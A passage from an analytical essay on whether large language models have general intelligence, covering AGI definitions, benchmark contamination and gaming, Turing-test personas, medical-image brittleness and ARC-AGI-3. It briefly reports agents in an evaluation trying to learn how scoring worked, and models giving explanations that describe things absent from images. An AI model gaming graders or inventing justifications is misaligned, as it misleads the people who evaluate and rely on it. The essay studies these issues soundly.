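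Even so, the definition is a battery of tests, and a score of 100% "signifies AGI". This is hard to reconcile with the longer version's claim that benchmark performance, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, who put his name to both, could reply that the battery differs from an ordinary benchmark because it specifies tasks without fixing the questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time. If they suspect that a company has trained on the questions, they are supposed to reword them or write similar new ones. These precautions are sensible, but accepting them means accepting that good enough tests could show general intelligence. The objection to Chen and colleagues then has to be that their tests cover too little or are too easy to game, which has to be argued for each test.

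### Whether people are general

Almost all these definitions use humans as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake. People evolved to do tasks that mattered for survival, and they seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people.

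Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The Carlsen example shows only that people play chess poorly by a machine's standards, whereas generality is about the range of things people can learn to do at all. The argument from limited resources is better, but it counts against universality, which Chen and colleagues explicitly do not require. The argument is also not new. Pennachin and Goertzel had already written that human intelligence is "not all that general", and Goertzel has since pointed out that some systems can still be more general than others.

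Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had answered this in 2007 by pointing out that their measure, unlike the theorem, does not give all problems equal weight. The proposal to abandon the word "general" therefore seems unnecessary. Goldfeder and colleagues' alternative is closer to the rebuttal's concerns. They would judge machines by how quickly they adapt to new tasks, and they criticise the essay for treating language alone as sufficient. They prefer Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

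### What Chen and colleagues left out

The essay's starting definition, based on almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, was already in use. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Researchers in the field have also long judged machines by their performance. If Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI, they did so through what they say it does not require.

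The charge of redefinition is most clearly fair for autonomy. Goertzel and Pennachin included autonomous self-control in their definition, Voss asked for self-directed learning, and OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous". By any of these standards, an oracle that answers only when asked would not have been an AGI. The charge is less clear for learning. Chen and colleagues say only that a system need not learn from few examples, not that it need not learn at all. But they do not require, as the founders of the field did, that a machine keep acquiring abilities after its makers have finished with it.

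The rebuttal also draws selectively on past definitions. Pennachin and Goertzel imagined programs with their own "thoughts, worries, feelings", which Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not require. Marcus's own 2022 definition, quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, covers any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as resourceful and reliable as a person. It does not mention autonomy or a particular inner process. Marcus proposed to test for such intelligence by checking whether a single system could succeed at three out of five tasks, including Wozniak's coffee test.

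Scientists often refine their terms, so past usage cannot settle what the word should mean now, but there is a practical reason to respect it. For two decades AGI researchers told the public that an AGI would direct itself and keep learning, and many people who read that AGI has arrived will assume that such a machine exists. Chen and colleagues could have avoided that misunderstanding by claiming only that LLMs have general intelligence.

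## How test scores can be gamed

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that benchmarks are "often easily gamed". They think developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves, or on synthetic data that closely resemble them, as the money at stake grows. They name one system that passed a test without deserving to, the chatbot Eugene Goostman, but give no figures for how much such practices add to a score. Other researchers have measured the effects of several of these practices, which vary widely in size.

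Many benchmarks are open to doubt even when nobody tries to game them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample came from research conferences up to 2024, so it missed the tests that companies publish without peer review. Careless test design also differs from gaming, because it can lower scores as well as raise them.

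### Answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers train on much of the public internet, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when everyone acts in good faith.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and the industry used it widely. The company later explained why it had stopped reporting the scores in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The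 bug reports and original fixes are public, and many AI developers train their models on them.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, a repair to Django passes the hidden tests only if it adds an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that the parameter was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

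Thirty-one of 500 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memorization on this scale could produce half a year of apparent progress. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI does not show that memorization explains all 31 successes, and models may also have memorized fixes for tasks that were not considered impossible.

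OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code. This shows that contamination occurred, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks it affected. The company now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

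### Practice on similar questions

Developers can also train a model on questions that resemble those in the test without copying any of them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of such training.

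Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured the distortion by giving every model the same practice before the test. They used small open models, most built for mathematics. They first trained each model on a single question with a known answer, which taught it the format. The model then answered the benchmark's questions repeatedly without an answer key, and earned a reward whenever an answer matched the one it gave most often. In the published results, versions that developers had trained for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than their base model. After equal practice, that lead almost disappeared. One exception was a version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which stayed ahead.

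Wang and Heckel checked whether models gain an unfair advantage by practising on the test questions without the answers. They let models practise on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores hardly differed.

This result supports the rebuttal less strongly than it first appears to. Most of an apparent advance in reasoning turned out to be familiarity with the test, but the gap closed because the base model improved. One solved question and the model's own guesses can hardly have taught it much mathematics, so its original score probably understated its ability. Wang and Heckel found something similar with a benchmark of clinical decisions, where base models did poorly at first and about as well as doctors after practice.

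Unequal practice therefore distorts comparisons between models much more than it distorts the evidence that models of this kind can solve the problems at all. Chen and colleagues need only that evidence for their argument. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, so he would still want to know how much practice the skill had taken.

### The best of many private attempts

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. It let a few companies test versions privately and withhold any score they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

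Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score works even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between its two entries. Suppose the luck in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what their error margins imply. On average, the best of two identical entries will then score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. A company can gain more if its versions really differ, and two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile.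 Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

A difference of 20 points can decide which company is in first place, but it matters little to the dispute about general intelligence. On this scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

Private entries also give the company visitors' questions to train on, which is probably the larger benefit. The questions are somewhat predictable, since 7.3% of those that Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and had another LLM compare the copies' answers with those of a Meta model on a set of hard Arena questions. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons,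 while the one whose training data was 70% from Arena won 49.9%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the same change lowered the score from 66.5% to 65.9%. Singh and colleagues infer that the gains were specific to the Arena. That seems mostly right, although a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether answers are better written, and the model may have learned something useful about what people want from a reply. Anyone who saw only the Arena result would still have badly overestimated the model's general progress.

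### Loopholes and errors in grading

A program can pass tests that try only five inputs by storing the five correct outputs, without solving the problem. SWE-bench Verified makes this harder by hiding its tests. Guessing can raise scores on multiple-choice questions, which 40% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used at least in part. Automated graders can overrate work that only looks finished. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked.

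Many of the errors that people have found by examining grading closely, though, had lowered the models' scores. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often the tests required a detail that the task did not, such as a function name that was missing from the description. Other tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. The faulty tasks make up about 82, or 16%, of the benchmark's tasks, so a model that had memorised nothing would struggle to score much above 84%. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark on its own systems, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

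However, this audit was unlikely to find tasks that were too lenient, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass tasks with loopholes. The 59.4% figure is the share of apparently hard tasks that were unfair, so it can't be used to estimate how many apparently easy tasks were too lenient.

### The Turing test and its human judges

Both sides appeal to the Turing test, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues put machines' reported passes down partly to gullible judges. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the most careful version so far. (Benjamin Bergen is not the essay's Leon Bergen, although both work in San Diego.)

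Each judge exchanged text messages with two hidden partners at once, a person and a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Both partners tried to seem human. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the person about half the time. If they pick it more than half the time, they find it more human than the people it competes with.

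Jones and Bergen tested three LLMs and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three LLMs played with minimal instructions, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background on the game and recent news. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also played with a "persona" prompt, a page of directions for playing a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the person.

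| System | Instructions | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21 | 17 | 25 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the extra 37 points cannot reflect a difference in either. Jones and Bergen answer that an LLM is flexible partly because it readily takes on a role, and that it matters little whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt get the credit. Their point about flexibility is fair, but the persona works partly by concealing what the model knows, since it includes the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to."

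The lowest scores in the table also make it hard to treat the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA cannot, yet they scored almost the same. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

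The rebuttal's example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. At a 2014 event in London, it convinced about a third of the judges that it was human. The organisers declared that it had passed because Turing had predicted that machines would fool 30% of judges. It would have failed by Jones and Bergen's standard, but its persona closely resembled GPT-4.5's. Both characters are young and have an excuse for odd phrasing and for not knowing things.

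The disguise does not fully explain GPT-4.5's success, though. In each game the judge compared it directly with a real person, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human almost three times out of four. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can fail this test for a superficial reason, such as sounding too formal, but that stylistic tricks are not enough to beat a person who is also trying to seem human.

The evidence for the charge that the judges were gullible is mixed. Neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots made people consistently better at telling the model from the human. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit a panel of experts, and the judges who said something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. Better-briefed judges might well have identified GPT-4.5 as the machine.

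Jones and Bergen picked the best of several attempts, much as companies did on Chatbot Arena. They chose the persona and the two strongest models after a pilot study with five prompts and seven LLMs. Unlike the companies, they reported the selection and then tested their choice on new participants, so luck in the pilot could not inflate the final scores.

### Questions that no model had seen

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has published or shared. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test built on this principle. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics, including fluid flow, particle physics and gravitation, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties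 would need considerably longer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. None of the five solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question.

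Some of the wrong answers show why recall was not enough. One problem about a kind of black hole closely resembles a published calculation, but is set in four dimensions instead of five. Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper without adapting them, and failed. Astra adapted them and solved the resulting equations numerically, work that had taken one of the paper's authors about a day.

The design prevents most kinds of gaming. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once in each condition and published every result, so nobody could pick the best of many attempts. Because they scored numerical answers, graders had little room to reward an answer that only looked right. The known grading errors went against Astra, which at first appeared to have failed several more problems, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions and Astra's answers turned out to be correct.

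A few specialists had used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. With 50 problems and a single run, a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. The researchers also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. When they switched off web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50, which suggests that it has memorised a large part of the physics literature. Physicists learn the literature too, so this is hardly cheating, but it means that the new questions mostly called for known methods.

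Solving a well-defined problem is also only one stage of research. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, which they cannot quantify, current agents are bad at swapping a problem that proves too hard for an easier, equally interesting one. GPT-6 Astra appeared seven months after the essay, so its result is stronger support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion than for the evidence they had at the time.

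### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, was one of the researchers who described training on the test task. He accepts almost every criticism of benchmarks but still wants to keep them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He makes this case in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an article of the same name for the institute.

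Hardt is puzzled that benchmarks worked for so long. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions secret. Instead, they put them on the internet and competed over the same questions for years, which ought to have made the results worthless. Yet when researchers compared image classifiers on different collections of pictures, the models ranked in much the same order. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When they trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy, by contrast, does not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing benchmarks reliably provide.

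LLMs have made rankings less reliable because each company trains on its own secret mixture of data, which prepares some models for a test better than others. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) recommends making this the default. Wang and Heckel's version of this method needs only one solved example.

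He is less optimistic about two other problems. Rankings that combine many tasks are unstable, and adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. People are also becoming unable to grade the best models. LLMs can do the grading, but they favour their own answers. When the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

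Hardt's defence is of limited help to Chen and colleagues. A sound ranking can show that GPT-6 Astra is better at physics calculations than GLM 5.3, or that this year's models are better than last year's. But the essay compares models with people, and Hardt agrees with the critics that test scores are especially misleading for that comparison. His remedy doesn't work there either, because nobody can give a person and an LLM the same preparation. Human olympiad contestants also practise on years of past papers without devaluing their medals, but we know from long experience what else human medallists can usually do. We have much less experience of that kind with LLMs.

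### How much of the essay's evidence could be gaming

A score can be open to gaming without anyone having gamed it. OpenAI gave a good example of the evidence needed when it found models reproducing particular repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer nothing comparable about the olympiads or the doctoral-level problems in the essay. But Chen and colleagues cannot assume that those scores are clean, because companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data.

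Gaming weakens the essay's Turing-test tier most, because a page of instructions on how to play its part moved the same model from a clear failure among the students to a comfortable pass. Chen and colleagues can still cite the result as evidence of fluent conversation, which is most of what that tier covers. The doctoral-level problems are open to contamination wherever the questions or close copies of them are online, so scores on those problems should count for less. If the effect is similar to that on SWE-bench Verified, about six points, it could easily reorder the leading models, but it could not make a system that fails most of the problems look like an expert. The olympiads are much less exposed to contamination because they use new problems each year.

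Neither a teenage persona nor remembered Python repairs can explain why the same models do well on so many tests, because the persona does not help with a physics calculation and the repairs do not help with a new olympiad problem. Practice on similar questions might explain it, since developers can supply such practice for almost any test with a familiar form, including the olympiads and perhaps the physics problems. Another high score on the same kind of question will not show whether the practice has produced an ability or only a habit tied to that kind of question. Researchers have to change the questions to find out, as they did in the medical stress tests that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite.

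## Whether ability carries over to changed and unfamiliar tasks

A test score measures how well a system did on one set of questions. Even if nobody has gamed the test, the system may do worse on the cases people later give it, because they differ from those in the test or the system's training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

Suppose a model reads 95% of ordinary chest X-rays correctly, but only 50% of those from an unusual type of scanner. On a test with nine ordinary X-rays for every unusual one, it scores 90.5%. In a hospital where half the X-rays come from the unusual scanner, the same model will be right only 72.5% of the time. The test score was accurate for the test's mix of X-rays, but the hospital's mix is different. If the hospital then buys a third type of scanner, the test score doesn't directly measure how well the model will read X-rays from it.

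People also do worse when conditions change, such as when they drive on the other side of the road, but they usually adapt. Both sides expect a general intelligence to adapt too, so failures by models on slightly altered or unfamiliar tasks would count against the essay.

### Medical questions with altered pictures and options

The rebuttal's main evidence of brittleness comes from *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research. To find out how leading models arrived at their answers, they altered medical questions that the models had answered well. Most of the questions came from two benchmarks, drawn from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and the medical journal JAMA. Each question briefly describes a patient, shows one or more medical images and lists possible answers.

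For several of the tests, Gu and colleagues used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. Random guessing would score 20% on these questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after each change. A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did badly even on unaltered questions.

| Change | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
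|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture removed (JAMA) | 1,141 | 87 → 83 | 85 → 75 | 85 → 83 | 80 → 78 | 70 → 69 |
| Picture removed (NEJM) | 743 | 81 → 68 | 80 → 65 | 81 → 67 | 76 → 66 | 67 → 37 |
| Picture removed where clinicians thought it essential | 175 | 66 → 38 | 67 → 37 | 62 → 38 | 59 → 34 | 46 → 3 |
| Options reordered, no picture | 175 | 38 → 32 | 37 → 33 | 38 → 31 | 34 → 34 | 3 → 1 |
| Options reordered, with picture | 175 | 66 → 71 | 67 → 70 | 62 → 64 | 59 → 55 | 46 → 47 |
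| All four wrong options replaced, no picture | 175 | 38 → 20 | 37 → 17 | 38 → 20 | 34 → 17 | 3 → 2 |
| All four wrong options replaced, with picture | 175 | 66 → 91 | 67 → 93 | 62 → 89 | 59 → 85 | 46 → 84 |
| Picture swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83 → 52 | 81 → 48 | 77 → 53 | 72 → 38 | 37 → 42 |

Clinicians judged that a reader could answer most of the JAMA questions from the text, so the small drops there are not a sign of trouble. The 175 questions that require the picture are more revealing. Without it, a system should decline to answer or score about 20%. GPT-4o mostly declined, but the other four models in the table got between 34% and 38% right.

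Those models must have been using clues other than the picture. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, accuracy fell to about chance. Many of the questions are little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the clue was probably in the original set of options. Either the models remembered the set from a published quiz, or writers of such quizzes choose wrong options in a predictable way.

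A rough calculation shows how much this inflates a score. Suppose GPT-5 either reads the picture correctly or guesses. If its guesses had been right 20% of the time, a score of 66% would mean it had read 58% of the pictures correctly. Its guesses were right 38% of the time, so the same score means it read only 46% correctly. The shortcuts made GPT-5 look considerably better at reading pictures than it was, but most of its right answers still depended on the picture.

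Gu and colleagues also write that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but their results from reordering the answer options support this only weakly. With the picture included, as it would be in practice, the three best models did slightly better after the reordering. Without it, GPT-5 fell from 66 right answers out of 175 to 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers could also have flipped in both directions, which total accuracy would not show.

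Swapping the picture exposed a more serious fault. The new image made a previously wrong option correct while everything else stayed the same, so a model that reads images reliably should have changed its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points and Gemini's by 33. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. The original 40 pictures also seem to have been unusually easy, since GPT-5 got 83% right with them but only 66% on the larger set. Some of the drop may therefore be a return to normal difficulty. A model that ignored the picture and kept its old answers would have got almost everything wrong. GPT-5 was right about half the time, so it could use the images, but not reliably.

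When Gu and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found right answers supported by descriptions of things that were not in the picture. Newer models did modestly better even on the altered questions. These results cover models from 2024 and 2025, which later systems have replaced. They are good evidence that high scores on medical benchmarks overstated what those models could do. They are less useful for comparing models with people, because the accuracy tables include no scores for doctors, and human candidates also guess from the way a question is written.

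### Games without instructions

Altering a familiar question shows how far an ability depends on the question's details. To test whether a system can adapt, researchers need tasks that are new to it, which Chollet has been designing since 2019. Each task in his first collection, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. LLMs did badly on it until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

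The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, suspects that developers then weakened the test, intentionally or not, by training models on similar puzzles. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. The hidden test puzzles will then resemble its training data even though nobody has leaked them. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, in its written reasoning, called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. This matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles, which was not in the prompt.

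ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then combine what it has learned on later levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from books would help little. They also made the 110 hidden games unlike the 25 public ones.

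The score depends on how many moves the player needs, compared with people who are seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels in the same game, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that finishes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many moves, it would score only 10%. The final result is the average over all the games.

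The foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among players who completed it. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives it as 458.

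The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. In *momom2's shortform*, a post on an online forum, momom2 complains that the designers chose the measure to guarantee high human scores and to punish anything lower. The complaint has some merit. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept 135. About half of the people who complete a level need more moves than the baseline and would lose marks, while those who give up would get none.

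But the scoring rule cannot explain the gap at launch. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 scored less. The foundation stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of moves, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%, of that level's marks. With a score of 0.5%, Opus must have completed levels worth at most about an eighth of the total. People were far ahead under any reasonable scoring rule. A month after the essay appeared, leading models were failing at simple unfamiliar games that ordinary people could learn in minutes.

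Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% in the spring. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in another. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, by GPT-6.2 Astra, along with users' complaints about the model's failures elsewhere. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December figures.

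| Model | Date of score | Standard set-up (%) | With provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps from one move to the next only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to this harness, the software around the model. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. Constantin also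 points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups.

She is right about the comparison, but a model that remembers its own reasoning is not getting outside help with a game. Human players know why they made their last move, and they would also do worse if they had to reconstruct it from notes before every turn. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no advice on how to play. By contrast, a harness from Duke University was designed by people who had worked with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The rebuttal's complaint about human scaffolding applies well to that harness, because people had supplied a strategy that worked for some games and not for others, but it hardly applies to the adapter. Even in the standard set-up,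 the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months.

Astra's play also looks like adaptation. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each strange game as short logical statements and made up a shorthand to keep track of play.

A high score doesn't require a general system, though. The foundation also runs competitions for programs that people build specially for its tests, and nobody would call these programs generally intelligent. In 2026 the best entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% on a separate set of hidden games. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top competition score of 24%. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal, and a model with 76 million parameters, very small by the standards of LLMs, scored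 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

The result is therefore much better evidence about a model if nobody has prepared it for the test. The foundation tries to rank only unprepared models, but it cannot inspect the companies' training data. Developers had 25 public games to imitate and a good commercial reason to do so. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed an LLM with custom scaffolding at 100% on the public games. Because the hidden games differ from the public ones, practice on imitations should help less than it did with the grid puzzles, but it may still have helped.

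The scoring also ignores how much a model reasons between moves, and there is no limit on that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players earned at most about $20 a game. That cost matters by Chollet's standard but not by Chen and colleagues'. The games also test only part of what the rebuttal means by self-direction, because the model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win. ARC-AGI-3 does not require new ideas, but the foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will.

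ARC-AGI-3 would have been excellent support for Quattrociocchi and colleagues if it had existed when they wrote, but by December 2026 it had become some of the best evidence against them. Its games are small and well defined compared with most real work, but they are unfamiliar, and the best models now learn them about as efficiently as people do, at least when measured in moves.

### One general ability or several

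Chen and colleagues infer general intelligence from success in many domains. Psychologists have long made a similar inference about people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, lies behind this. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for the same pattern in LLMs. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, proceeded in three steps:

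1. He made a table with a row for each of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and a column for each of 14 benchmarks. More than half the cells are empty, mostly because companies drop old benchmarks and adopt new ones.
2. He calculated the correlations between columns. A correlation is 1 if the scores on two benchmarks rise together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.82.
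3. He calculated the first principal component. This is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Krakauer calls it G.

Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs and doctoral-level science. Among these models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. In people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

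These percentages depend on how strongly the benchmark scores correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. With five benchmarks, 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.875 between every pair. If the scores were uncorrelated, the first component would still explain 20%, because each of the five components would explain an equal share.

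Most of the models in the table differ in age, and later ones are better at nearly everything, which alone produces strong correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, not because a general ability explains both. Krakauer tried to remove the effect of age by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component then explained 77% of the variance, so models that scored well for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

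This correction doesn't remove other common causes. A company with more money can train a larger model on more data, which will probably raise all five scores. It can also train for all the popular benchmarks at once. One would expect a strong first component if models had a general ability, but also if developers had prepared them for tests in general. Finding one therefore doesn't help decide between Chen and colleagues' explanation of the scores and the rebuttal's.

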